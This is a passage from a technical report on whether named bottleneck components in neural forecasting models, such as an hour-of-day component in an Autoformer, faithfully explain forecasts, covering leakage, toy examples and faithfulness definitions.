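# Are named bottleneck components in forecasting models faithful explanations or post hoc labels?

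## Named components in forecasting models, and what makes a name faithful

A forecasting model uses past measurements, such as the hourly electricity use of a few hundred customers, to estimate the values that come next. Many such models are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's learned numbers why a particular forecast came out high or low. To address this, designers can build the network so that its computation passes through a few internal parts, each tied to a quantity people understand, such as the hour of the day, the trend or soil moisture. Each of these parts is a bottleneck component, and the quantity it is tied to is its concept. If the forecast changes when the "hour of day" part changes, the part's name may explain why, depending on what the part does in the computation. A name that misdescribes what the part does is, in this report, a post hoc label, even if the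 designers chose it before training.

### The forecasting task

The main example below is a long-term forecaster from the University of Amsterdam, described in *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers for Time Series* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2026). The model receives an input window of I time steps, with d measured variables at each step. It also receives a timestamp for each of these steps and for each of the O future steps that make up the horizon. Each timestamp gives the hour of day, day of week, day of month and day of year. Future timestamps can be supplied because the calendar is known in advance. The model estimates all d variables at all O future steps. One of the datasets records the hourly consumption of 321 electricity customers from 2012 to 2014, with a horizon of 96 steps, so each forecast has 96 × 321 = 30,816 numbers.

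Two error measures score the result. With ŷ for an estimate, y for the true value and N for the number of estimates,

MSE = (1/N) Σ (ŷ − y)²  and  MAE = (1/N) Σ |ŷ − y|.

The mean squared error (MSE) gives large errors more weight than the mean absolute error (MAE) does. Errors of 1 and 3 units give an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 5, while two errors of 2 units each give the same MAE but an MSE of 4. Both measures depend only on the output, so two networks can have the same MSE and MAE while computing their forecasts in quite different ways.

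### Inside a transformer layer

The Amsterdam model is a transformer, a network that represents each time step as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The encoder layers process the input window, and a decoder turns the result into the forecast. Each encoder layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several parallel heads. For every time step, each head computes a weighted mixture of information from other time steps, and a matrix W₀ combines the heads' outputs. The feed-forward block is a small two-stage network, FF(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

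Around each block runs a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output. If X enters the layer and X′ leaves it, then

S = LayerNorm(Att(X) + X)
X′ = LayerNorm(FF(S) + S)

where LayerNorm is a rescaling step. The "+ X" and "+ S" matter a great deal for named components. Because of them, information can travel past a block without the block doing anything to it.

The transformer here is the Autoformer (Wu et al., 2021). *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers* (van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema, 2024) describes two differences from the standard design. The Autoformer's heads compare whole stretches of the series with one another, whereas standard attention compares single steps. After each block, the model also computes a moving average, which is labelled "trend", and subtracts it. The encoder carries only the remainder forward, which stands for the seasonal part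 of the series.

### The concept bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the bottleneck idea its current form, using knee x-rays and bird photographs rather than forecasting data. For the x-rays, the network computes f(g(x)). The first part, g, maps an x-ray x to ten concept values, such as the severity of bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. The second part, f, predicts a grade of arthritis severity from those ten values alone. Radiologists had scored the ten concepts for the images in the dataset, so each concept had a true value to train against.

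Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- The *independent* bottleneck trains g to predict the concepts and trains f on the radiologists' true concept values.
- The *sequential* bottleneck trains g first, then trains f on whatever g puts out.
- The *joint* bottleneck trains both at once, and minimises the error in the grade plus λ times the error in the concepts.

The weight λ sets how much matching the concepts counts in training relative to predicting the grade accurately. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network. On the x-rays, the joint bottleneck was, if anything, slightly better than the ordinary network, with a root mean squared error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3. On the birds it was somewhat worse, getting the species wrong 19.9% of the time against 17.5%.

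This design allows concept interventions. A radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can overwrite that one number and rerun f. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by filling in the true values of two concepts, the error on the x-rays dropped from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They caution that the intervention changes a number inside the model and not the knee itself, a caveat that also applies to forecasting. Swelling may predict arthritis without causing it, and a model can still use swelling to make its prediction. Faithfulness in this sense concerns the model's computation, so an explanation can be faithful even if the model is wrong about the world.

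### An Autoformer with named components

Few time series come with expert labels at every step, so Van Sprang and colleagues use two concepts that are available for almost any series. The first is the output of a linear autoregressive (AR) model, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past values. They fit this model to the same training data beforehand, and anyone can inspect its weights. The second concept is the hour of day, taken from the timestamps.

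Van Sprang and colleagues use an Autoformer with three encoder layers. The middle layer is the bottleneck, which they divide into three components. Training pushes component 1 to resemble the AR model and component 2 to resemble the hour of day. Component 3 is free, meaning that it has no assigned concept and the model can use it to pass on whatever else the forecast needs. Depending on the version of the design, the components are either three attention heads or three contiguous slices of the feed-forward block's output. In both versions, they remove the residual connection around the block that contains the components, because otherwise any information, including the concepts, could bypass them.

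The training loss is

L = (1 − α) · MSE + α · (1 − mean CKA).

Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) scores how similar two sets of representations are, from 0 to 1. The mean CKA includes only the components that have a concept. The weight α is 0.3 in the main experiments. Suppose the two named components score 0.5 and 0.9 and the forecast has an MSE of 0.2. The mean CKA is then 0.7, so the concept term adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.09 to the loss and the forecast term adds 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

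The bottleneck in Koh's x-ray model passes on one number per concept, whereas a component here is a whole block of numbers that training pushes towards its concept. The designers say they want the component to be similar to the concept, not identical. This leaves the network room to forecast well, but it means the component can also hold other information.

Adding a bottleneck with named components did not reduce accuracy much on the electricity data. An Autoformer of similar size without a bottleneck had an MSE of 0.202 in one set of five runs. (A second set averaged 0.280, but with a standard deviation of 0.165, which looks like one failed run.) The feed-forward bottleneck scored 0.207 and the attention bottleneck 0.231. On the traffic data, the feed-forward bottleneck appears to beat the original Autoformer, 0.393 against 0.613. But 0.393 ± 0.013 is also the attention bottleneck's MAE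 in the neighbouring column, and the same feed-forward design without a free component scored 0.627, so the 0.393 seems at least as likely to be a copying error as a real improvement.

The AR model itself has the lowest error of all the models on four of the six datasets. On the weather data, its MSE is 0.006, against 0.271 for the better of the two bottleneck models. So a network with a component trained to resemble the AR model can forecast far worse than the AR model does. The component may not fully capture the AR forecast, or the later layers may use it poorly, but the errors alone don't show which.

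### Where a name comes from

The hour-of-day component is named after the concept it was trained to match, as is usual in concept bottlenecks. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey of methods for finding concepts in networks, describes this arrangement as one dedicated neuron per concept, with concept labels in the training data to tie each neuron to its concept.

Other names come from a restricted mathematical form. The Autoformer's "trend" is called a trend because it is a moving average, a common way to estimate one, and not because the model was trained on examples of trends. From the form, a reader can learn how the model computes the quantity, but much less about what the quantity represents. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Position*, a paper on interpretable time series models, with an engineer who monitors a machine for overheating. A simple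 linear update rule could satisfy every physical constraint she cares about and still operate on internal numbers that have no connection to heat or wear.

A name can also come from inspection after training. For example, *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* uses probes to find out which layers of large pretrained forecasters encode which concepts, and whether a linear readout can recover them. In the Amsterdam study, van Sprang and colleagues named two components of a layer before training but gave component 3 no concept. After training, they looked at its contribution to the forecast and concluded that it seems to pick up high-frequency patterns.

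There are reasons to trust names chosen before training more than names assigned afterwards. De Felice and colleagues argue that an explanation produced afterwards is a different model from the one that makes the prediction, so the patterns it extracts may not be the ones the prediction depends on. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to find ten x-ray concepts in an ordinary network, the average concept error was 0.68, against 0.53 for reading the concepts out of a bottleneck. Even with a good probe, they had no clear way to edit one concept alone.

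These are good reasons to build concepts into a model, but they don't justify trusting a name just because it was chosen in advance. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified. They note that researchers had made this claim about attention weights before later work cast doubt on it. Koh's paper gives two examples of the problem. In the first, a network learns concepts as a side task, on a branch that does not lead to the prediction. The concept values may be very accurate, but overwriting them changes nothing because the prediction never depended on them. In the second, a joint bottleneck with λ set too low learned poorly aligned concepts, and replacing them with the true values made its predictions slightly worse.

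*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that concepts built in during training did not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in the input. That result rests on post hoc interpretability methods, some of which are suspect because they produce the same output even after the model's weights are randomised. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) avoid this weakness in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They freeze a trained image network, insert a concept layer near the end, and fill that layer with meaningless random projections. The classifier on top still reaches competitive accuracy. This is possible because, if the network's internal activations vary along only m directions, m or more random projections generally preserve all the information in them, and a flexible classifier can use that information as if the bottleneck were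 absent. Accuracy would be the same whatever names the projections were given, so good accuracy is not evidence that a name is faithful.

A name given after training can also be accurate. Suppose an analyst looks at the free component and guesses that it carries the height of the evening peak. She then swaps in values from a day with a higher peak, and the forecast's evening peak rises by the right amount. If repeated swaps give the same result, she has good evidence that the name is accurate.

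### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg draw the distinction that most later work relies on, between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and it can be one without the other. They illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. The system highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words and get better at their task, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model computed its answers.

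A plot of a named component can look like a good explanation even when the forecast doesn't depend on that component. Electricity use follows a daily rhythm, so an hour-of-day component that shows a clean 24-hour wave looks convincing, but the plot would be the same if later layers multiplied the component by zero. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement of an explanation's quality kept out of tests of faithfulness because it measures plausibility. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short of the full model loses information, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough, for which model and on which inputs.

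Later papers define faithfulness more precisely. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they also go through the same steps. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) studies the explanations that language models write for their own answers. It scores each concept on its true causal effect on the answer and on the effect that the explanation implies, and defines faithfulness as the agreement between the two scores. This applies fairly directly to named components, since the name "hour of day" also implies an effect, namely that a later hour should move the daily pattern along. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats faithfulness as a counterfactual test, which compares the predicted effect of a change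 with what the model does when someone makes that change.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. For named components, it therefore helps to say which aspect is meant.

### Five claims in one name

"This is the hour-of-day component" can mean at least five things.

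| Claim | What it says of the hour-of-day component | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The component carries the hour of day. | Nobody can recover the hour from the component's values. |
| Use | Changing the component changes the forecast. | The forecast stays the same whatever values go in. |
| Meaning | Changing the component changes the forecast as a change of hour should. | The forecast changes, but in some other way. |
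| Purity | The component carries nothing else that the forecast depends on. | Among inputs with the same hour, differences in the component still alter the forecast. |
| Exclusivity | The hour reaches the forecast only through this component. | With the component frozen, a change in the timestamps still alters the forecast through the hour. |

Content and use are the easiest to separate. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions from faces, credits causal mediation analysis with the same distinction, between information that exists in a representation and information the model uses. Meaning requires use, since a component with no effect on the forecast cannot have the right effect. But showing that a component is used is not enough to establish its meaning, because scrambling almost any working part of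 a network will change the output somehow.

Purity differs from content because a component that carries the named concept may also carry other information. An ordinary concept bottleneck model learns to predict the concept from the component, which ensures that the component carries the concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a "minimal" version that also learns to predict the component from the concept. If that works well, the concept accounts for nearly everything in the component. Leakage occurs when a component holds extra information and the rest of the model uses it.

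A named component is exclusive only if no other part of the network carries its concept to the prediction. Koh and colleagues consider adding a side channel from the input to the prediction to make up for concepts missing from the list, but note that this would prevent clean interventions on a single concept, because the side channel may also carry it. In the Amsterdam forecaster, the timestamps of the future steps are an obvious candidate for such a route. The encoder receives the timestamps of the input window, but those of the future steps enter the model separately and never pass through the bottleneck.

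Papers use the word "faithful" for different claims. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept projection faithful if it predicts the true concept as well as possible on the task's data, so their criterion concerns content. De Felice and colleagues require more in their definition of semantic alignment. An internal variable must equal its concept given the observed series, and the mechanisms that connect the variables must come from a set the user accepts, such as linear or monotonic ones. Strict equality would ensure purity as well as content. But the definition still allows an accepted mechanism to give the concept a weight of zero, unless the user forbids it. De Felice and colleagues offer the definition only as a necessary condition for interpretability.

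Not everyone needs all five. An operator who wants to correct a faulty clock by editing one component needs both meaning and exclusivity, because without exclusivity the faulty time will still reach the forecast through other parts of the model. A regulator who wants to know whether a forecast depended on the hour could rely on use alone.

### An accurate component that does nothing

A toy model shows how far a name can be right and still mislead. Take an hourly series that repeats exactly every day, s(t) = sin(2πt/24), with t in hours since midnight. The task is to forecast the value at hour t. The model has two components:

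- Component 1 takes t from the timestamp and computes s(t). Its name is "daily cycle".
- Component 2 holds the measured value from 24 hours earlier. Its name is "past values".

The decoder weights component 1 by w and component 2 by 1 − w, then adds them. Because the series repeats daily, both components equal s(t), so the forecast is w·s(t) + (1 − w)·s(t) = s(t), which is exactly right for every w.

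If w = 0, component 1 still copies the daily cycle exactly, so it passes any test that compares the component with its concept. But the decoder multiplies it by zero, so replacing its values with noise would not change the forecast. The name accurately describes the component's content but wrongly implies that the forecast uses it. The cycle still reaches the forecast through component 2, whose past values contain it, so exclusivity fails as well.

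To expose the difference, someone has to make the clock and the measurements disagree. Let the target be 6 in the morning, where s = 1, and set the timestamp back by six hours, so that component 1 computes s(0) = 0. Component 2 still holds 1. The forecast becomes 1 − w:

| Weight w on component 1 | Forecast, correct clock | Forecast, clock six hours slow | Verdict on "daily cycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
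| 0 | 1 | 1 | No use |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Use; half the expected effect |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Use and meaning |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | Use, but the effect has the wrong sign |

In the last row, where w = −1, a change of clock that should lower the forecast by 1 raises it by 1. This is the easiest row to misjudge, because removing the component would badly damage the forecast, and an analyst might take that as evidence that the name is faithful. The row with w = 0.5 shows why Jacovi and Goldberg's preference for degrees of faithfulness is sensible. The name there is neither true nor false, and it is more accurate to say that about half the cycle comes through the component.

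Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The toy example also bears on this assumption. All four models in the table make identical predictions whenever the clock and measurements agree, and in ordinary test data they always agree.

Training would not resolve this either. Component 2 is a linear autoregressive model with a weight of 1 on the value a day earlier and 0 on everything else. The toy therefore has the same two named parts as the Amsterdam forecaster, a clock and an AR model, and the Amsterdam loss applies to it directly. Both components match their concepts perfectly, so the mean CKA is 1, and the forecast is perfect, so the MSE is 0. The loss is then 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 1) = 0, its minimum, for every w. Real series are noisier than a sine wave, so some weights would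 give a lower loss than others, but only because they forecast better. Neither term of the loss measures whether the decoder uses a component in the way its name suggests.

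## What the design of the bottleneck guarantees

A network's architecture determines which values can affect which others, regardless of training. Claims about a component that follow from the architecture alone need no test, but the architecture guarantees almost nothing about any single named component.

### A closed bottleneck

In the strictest design, which is that of Koh's x-ray model, the forecast is f(ĉ), where ĉ = g(x) and f has no other input. The usual justification is a statement about independence. With c for the true concept values, De Felice and colleagues write it as

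P(Y, c | x) = P(Y | c) · P(c | x),

which holds when the output Y is independent of the input X given c. Anyone who knows the concepts then has nothing to gain from the rest of the input.

The wiring guarantees only that two input windows with the same component values ĉ get the same forecast, because f takes ĉ as its input. These values can differ from the true values c, so windows with the same true concepts can get different forecasts if g maps them to different values of ĉ. Leakage comes from this gap between ĉ and c.

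The design alone guarantees none of the five claims. It doesn't guarantee content, because the wiring only provides a slot for the hour and training has to fill it. It doesn't guarantee use, because a forecast that varies must vary through some component, but f can multiply any particular one by zero. Even if f uses the hour, meaning and purity aren't guaranteed, since f may give the hour the wrong sign and g may store other things alongside it. Exclusivity comes closest. A closed bottleneck gives a complete list of routes to the forecast, so if no other component responds to the hour, the hour can only affect the forecast through its own component. But whether the others respond to it depends on training.

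Wiring is better at ruling out effects than at establishing them. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) remove connections between concepts and outputs according to a graph that the user draws. In their clothing example, the class "T-Shirt" depends directly on only one concept, "Tops", so we know without an experiment that the other concepts have no direct effect on it. A remaining connection does not prove that a concept has an effect, since the connection's weight may be zero.

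Restricting a component's input works similarly. A component that receives only the timestamp can't hold today's temperature, so its purity is certain. The clock in the toy forecaster was restricted in this way. The Amsterdam components have no such restriction because they sit in the middle of the encoder, after attention has mixed information from the whole input window. The model of Kalampalikis and colleagues gives each concept its own portion of a feature vector, but every portion is computed from the whole image.

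### Ways past the components

A residual connection around the bottleneck turns f(ĉ) into f(ĉ, x), so the forecast is no longer guaranteed to depend on the input x only through the bottleneck components ĉ. Van Sprang and colleagues removed the residual connection from their model for this reason.

A free component turns f(ĉ) into f(ĉ, ψ(x)). Everything still passes through the bottleneck, but the ψ(x) part has no assigned concept. A free component with as many dimensions as the input can copy the input, which makes it equivalent to a residual connection. A narrow one restricts what can pass, although a few continuous numbers can hold a lot of information.

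Representing a concept as a vector keeps the model's connections the same but makes the component correspond less closely to the concept. Concept embedding models, a common design for image classifiers, give each concept a vector of, say, 16 numbers, and a scoring function reads the concept from it. If the score is linear, the vector can move in 15 independent directions without changing the score, while f receives all 16 numbers. The Amsterdam components are also blocks of numbers and have the same freedom to vary.

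### How a correct value carries extra information

Leakage is possible even when each concept is represented by a single number. Suppose an hourly load forecaster has one component, meant to encode only the hour of day and not the temperature. At 18:00 the load is 50 megawatts on mild days and 60 on cold days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A model given only the hour minimizes its mean squared error at 18:00 by forecasting 55, which leaves an error of 25.

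If g outputs 18.00 on mild days and 18.02 on cold ones, the later part f can round the value to get the hour and use the remainder to tell which kind of day it is. Its forecasts then become exact. The component is still an excellent estimate of the hour, with a mean squared error of (0 + 0.02²)/2 = 0.0002.

In joint training, where λ weights the concept error, the leaking model has a loss of 0.0002λ and the clean one a loss of 25, so the leaking model's loss is lower for any λ below 125,000. If λ is higher, training can shrink the offset from 0.02 to 0.002, which cuts the concept error by a factor of 100, and f can still use the offset just as well. Short of the limits of numerical precision, no λ makes the clean component the better solution. Predicting a concept well therefore doesn't prevent leakage, because a tiny error in the concept can hold all the extra information the forecast needs.

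Gradient descent is unlikely to find a code this tidy, but untidy codes also work. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites 2021 experiments in which the later part of the model could pick up information about other concepts, or about the answer itself, from concepts represented as probabilities or as the raw scores behind them.

This kind of leakage causes harm when someone intervenes. If an operator replaces 18.02 with the true hour, 18, the hour barely changes, but on a cold day the forecast falls from 60 to 50 because the edit erases the temperature information stored in the decimal.

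One blunt way to stop this is to round the component before f receives it, which removes the remainder. Another is to train f on true concept values, as in Koh's independent bottleneck, so that f never learns what 18.02 stands for. Either way, the squared error goes back to 25.

### Sufficient but not minimal

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces the problem to the training objective. Training an ordinary concept bottleneck raises the mutual information I(Z_j; C_j), which is the average amount by which knowing component Z_j reduces uncertainty about its concept C_j. This makes Z_j *sufficient* to recover C_j, but the objective doesn't require Z_j to be *minimal*, meaning free of other information. In the worst case, Z_j could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective perfectly.

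Interventions are difficult for the same reason. Setting a concept by hand requires knowing which component value corresponds to it, and no single value does if the component also depends on other things. For a yes-or-no concept with a sigmoid output, the input to the sigmoid would have to be plus or minus infinity to represent the concept exactly, so researchers instead use the 5th or 95th percentile of the component's values in the data. An hour component with leakage also has no single correct value, since 18.00 and 18.02 both correspond to 18:00.

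The "minimal" version adds the condition

I(Z_j; X | C_j) = 0,

which says that the input has nothing more to reveal about the component for anyone who already knows the concept. Training can't impose this exactly, so the model approximates it in two steps. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each component, and it penalises the squared distance between the component's noise-free value and a target that depends only on the concept. For a continuous concept, the target is 3 times the concept's value. An operator who wants to intervene writes in that target.

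Much of the guarantee comes from the noise, which prevents a leak from being both tiny and perfectly readable, as one can be in an ordinary bottleneck. In the load example, the target at 18:00 is 54. An offset of 0.02 hours between mild and cold days is now a gap of 0.06 units, against noise of size 1. Even if f had the hour from elsewhere, it could tell a cold day from a mild one only 51% of the time. For f to be right 84% of the time, the two kinds of day would have to be 2 units apart, equivalent to 40 minutes on the clock, and the penalty would be substantial.

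Some temperature information will still get through if it improves the forecast by more than it adds to the penalty, which is weighted by γ. The penalty therefore makes purity more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and it doesn't make the model more likely to use the component in its forecast.

### Scoring leakage

If neither wiring nor training can rule leakage out, someone has to measure it. Kalampalikis and colleagues compare the model's accuracy with the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the true concepts:

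Λ = max(ACC_model − ACC_optimal, 0).

Their concept "Tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. If the three are equally common, someone who knows only that a garment is a top can name its class correctly at most a third of the time. A model that gets 80% of them right has Λ = 0.47, and this extra accuracy must come from information beyond the concept. In forecasting, the natural counterpart is an error below the lowest that the true concepts allow. In the load example, that lowest error is 25, and the leaking model's error is 0.

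Λ can be zero even when a model leaks heavily, if the model forecasts too badly to beat the limit. The score also doesn't apply to models with a free component, which Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt because such models can legitimately beat the limit.

Two other scores examine the components directly. *Concept-task leakage* occurs when a component carries more information about the answer than its true concept does:

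I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).

At 18:00 in the load example, the true hour is constant, so it carries 0 bits about whether the load is 50 or 60, while the component's value carries 1 bit. *Interconcept leakage* occurs when a component carries more information about another concept than its own concept does, as when the decimals of the hour component reveal whether it is a weekend. Espinosa Zarlenga defines it by comparing a component with the other concept's true value, but the version below compares pairs of components.

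*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) computes both scores on a synthetic task in which a model sorts small pictures of cartoon robots into two types. The researchers wrote the rule that links body parts to type, so they know exactly which concepts matter. For this test they gave the models a flawed set of 12 concepts, like one that annotators might compile from a limited sample. The set covers six of the ten foot shapes, so 40% of the test robots have feet that no concept describes.

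| Model | What normally determines its answer | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | One predicted value per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | A learned vector per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | A random vector per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | An encoding of the whole image | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

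Skirzyński and colleagues explain that the energy-based model scores near zero, and so looks almost perfectly clean, because it predicts the robot's type from the image and not from the concepts displayed beside its answer. It switches to the concept values only after someone overwrites a concept. On another concept set, which an image-and-text model had labelled automatically, this switch lowered its accuracy from 83.8% before any intervention to 66.2% once the researchers had corrected at most one concept per robot.

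These figures come from a single training run, so the ranking of the other three models may not be stable. Whatever the ranking, the last row shows that a purity score can't detect when a model fails to use a component, because both scores are computed from the components, the true concepts and the answer, without f. The toy forecaster's clock, for example, would also score zero even when its weight is zero.

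The scores can also err in the other direction, by counting information that f ignores. Skirzyński and colleagues trained probes on the concept embedding model. Probes are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal values. For robots with unfamiliar feet, a probe distinguished pointy feet from flat ones 99% of the time, although no concept recorded the difference. The model barely used this difference for those robots. In one run, its output scores for pointy and flat feet differed by 8.4 when the feet were familiar and by 0.1 when they were unfamiliar.

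Another test by the same group does involve f. They intervened on each model by replacing its concept probabilities with its own yes-or-no verdicts, so a probability of 0.7 became a plain "yes". A model that relied only on the verdicts would keep its accuracy. The standard bottleneck lost no accuracy with correct, hand-specified concepts. With the automatically labelled concepts, it lost 11.3 percentage points on the robots concerned, compared with 14.7 points when the researchers wrote in the true values. Most of the harm apparently came from removing the extra information in the probabilities, rather than from changing verdicts.

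The test may overstate leakage a little, because turning 0.7 into "yes" also discards the model's uncertainty about the concept, which is arguably part of the concept's content. But that uncertainty alone can hardly explain the results on real photographs of 25 bird species. A bottleneck with automatically labelled concepts identified 84.8% of the birds, but only 44.5% after the researchers corrected every concept. A bottleneck with human-labelled concepts improved from 39.6% to 70.6% after the same correction. These too are single runs, but the first model lost nearly half its accuracy when its concepts were corrected, so it was not relying on them in the way their names suggest.

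### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the field has drawn the wrong conclusion from results like these. A pure bottleneck can be accurate only if its concepts are complete, meaning that the input adds almost no information about the answer once we know the concepts (I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0). Real concept sets are rarely complete. A model without the concept "scales", for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles, however pure its components. Unless the missing information enters some other way, the model will be too inaccurate to use. He argues that a pure model with missing concepts can't fully explain the answer either.

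He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Each component must split into a part that tracks its concept and a remainder R, and an intervention must change the first part but leave R unchanged.

- *Sufficiency*: the remainders supply the information that the concepts lack, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- *Localisation*: what a concept contributes to the answer sits in its own part, so that this part adds as much, given everything else in the bottleneck, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts.

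To obtain sufficiency, he adds a term to the training loss, the prediction error when every concept has its true value. With the true concepts filled in, f receives C and R, and the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty that remains:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

If interventions leave R intact and f is flexible enough, lowering the loss means raising I(Y; R | C), because the network can't change H(Y | C).

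His main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 free activations. With the extra loss term, it identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a pure bottleneck with the same 22 concepts. It predicted the concepts about as well, and correcting those predictions improved its answers. It also seemed to use the concepts similarly. For each species, he listed the five bottleneck values with the largest weights in each model. The two lists shared 4.31 entries on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two separately trained pure models. Without the extra loss term, they shared only 2.01.

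He seems to be right about accuracy, and forecasting strengthens his premise. Naming one of 200 bird species takes at most 7.6 bits of information, while a single electricity forecast has tens of thousands of numbers, and no short list of concepts could determine them all. But a lack of concepts can't justify letting other information in when one named concept forecasts better alone than the whole network does, as the AR model did on most of the Amsterdam datasets.

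The bird classifier also supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Its extra information is in 500 unnamed activations, which is a good argument for including free components, such as component 3 in the Amsterdam model. It does not justify letting an hour component carry temperature in its decimals, where someone reading the name would never look for it.

Matching lists of top weights also don't show how much of an answer comes from the named part. The classifier was right on at least a quarter of the birds where the pure model was wrong, and the 22 concepts are unlikely to explain that difference. A user who sees only the concepts would miss much of the reason for many answers.

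Localisation is harder for a forecaster to satisfy than for a bird classifier, because the concept can often be inferred from the past values of the series. In the toy forecaster, the clock and the value from 24 hours earlier both equal the daily cycle. Suppose the component holding the earlier value is free. If all hours are equally likely, knowing the hour on its own removes about 3.7 bits of uncertainty about the next value. But given the free component, the clock adds 0 bits, so localisation fails. The extra loss term can't fix this, because the toy's forecast is exact whatever the weight on the clock.

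Bird-image models may largely avoid this problem because they mispredict concepts. When a model gets a wing's colour wrong, the true value is new information, and training can lower the loss by teaching f to use it. An hour taken from the calendar is already correct, so supplying the true value gives f nothing new to learn from. Espinosa Zarlenga's explanation for localisation in his models, that networks tend to learn the simplest solution available, is only a hypothesis. He also sets aside the worry that leaky models fail when conditions change, treating it as a problem of neural networks in general. That may be fair, but an operator is especially likely to use a named component when conditions change.

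### From images to time series

All the measurements above come from classifiers, nearly all of them for images. The arguments about wiring and about sufficient but not minimal components apply to any network, including a forecaster, but the sizes of the effects may differ. The information scores are also much harder to compute for a forecast, because they require estimating how much a component reveals about thousands of continuous numbers instead of a single label.

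Time adds a requirement of its own. De Felice and colleagues describe a forecaster in three stages. An encoder turns the series so far into a state U_t, a propagation step uses it to compute the next state Z_{t+1}, and a decoder turns that into the output. They distinguish concepts that describe the system up to the present, such as whether a machine is overheating, from concepts whose future the user also wants to predict, such as thermal stress, the machine's accumulated exposure to heat. Their first definition, alignment of concepts, requires for every time t that

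P(U_t = C_t | x_{≤t}) = 1  and  P(Z_{t+1} = C_{t+1} | x_{≤t}) = 1,

where the first condition covers present concepts, the second covers predicted ones, and x_{≤t} is the series observed so far. Their second definition, alignment of mechanisms, requires the relations between variables to come from the set M that the user accepts: P(V_out | V_in) ∈ M.

The condition on predicted concepts has no equivalent for still images. De Felice and colleagues warn that without it, alignment could decay exponentially. Suppose the encoder measures thermal stress perfectly, at 10 units, and the true stress stays at 10. If the propagation step multiplies the value by 1.02 each time, the component's value is about 67 after 96 steps. Its name was accurate at the start of the horizon but badly wrong by the end, although a check of any single step would have found an error of only 2%.

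To prevent such drift, they suggest training with separate loss terms for the task, the concepts as encoded, and the concepts at later steps. The Amsterdam loss has counterparts of only the first two, so it measures whether the components match their concepts in the encoder but not whether they still match in the forecast. A model whose concepts stay aligned would also be easier to correct, because an engineer could correct the stress value once and the later estimates would update accordingly.

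De Felice and colleagues also allow a looser version than strict equality, in which a state may hold more detail than the concept as long as a translation function τ recovers the concept: τ(Z_t) = C_t. If τ rounds to the nearest hour, a component value of 18.02 passes even though it also carries the temperature. The looser version therefore guarantees that the component contains the concept, but not that it contains nothing else. When the concept is a single number, a component made of many numbers could satisfy only this version.

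They reply to the objection that interpretable models are less accurate by saying that residual paths around the bottleneck can restore accuracy while preserving interpretability. But they call controlling leakage through these paths in time series an open research direction in their practical guidelines. The evidence from image classifiers favours the more cautious statement in the guidelines.

How much anyone can check also depends on where the concepts come from. Forest et al. (2025) learn concepts without annotation, while Ma et al. (2025) start from physically motivated ones. A concept learned without annotation has no recorded true value, so nobody can compute its leakage or test it against the first definition until someone proposes what it represents. Any name it receives is a hypothesis about the finished model. A physical quantity has a meaning outside the model, so anyone can compare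 the component with measurements where they exist. But a physical motivation describes only what the designers intended. Training can put other information into a component called "thermal stress" as easily as into one called "hour of day", and the output of f need not depend on either.

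## Similarity scores between a component and its concept

Training determines what a bottleneck component represents, so researchers have to check its content afterwards. Van Sprang and colleagues do this with CKA, the similarity score from their training loss. On the electricity data, their hour-of-day component scores 0.99 out of a possible 1. How much that proves depends on what it takes to score 0.99, which we can work out by hand from the formula.

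### How the score works

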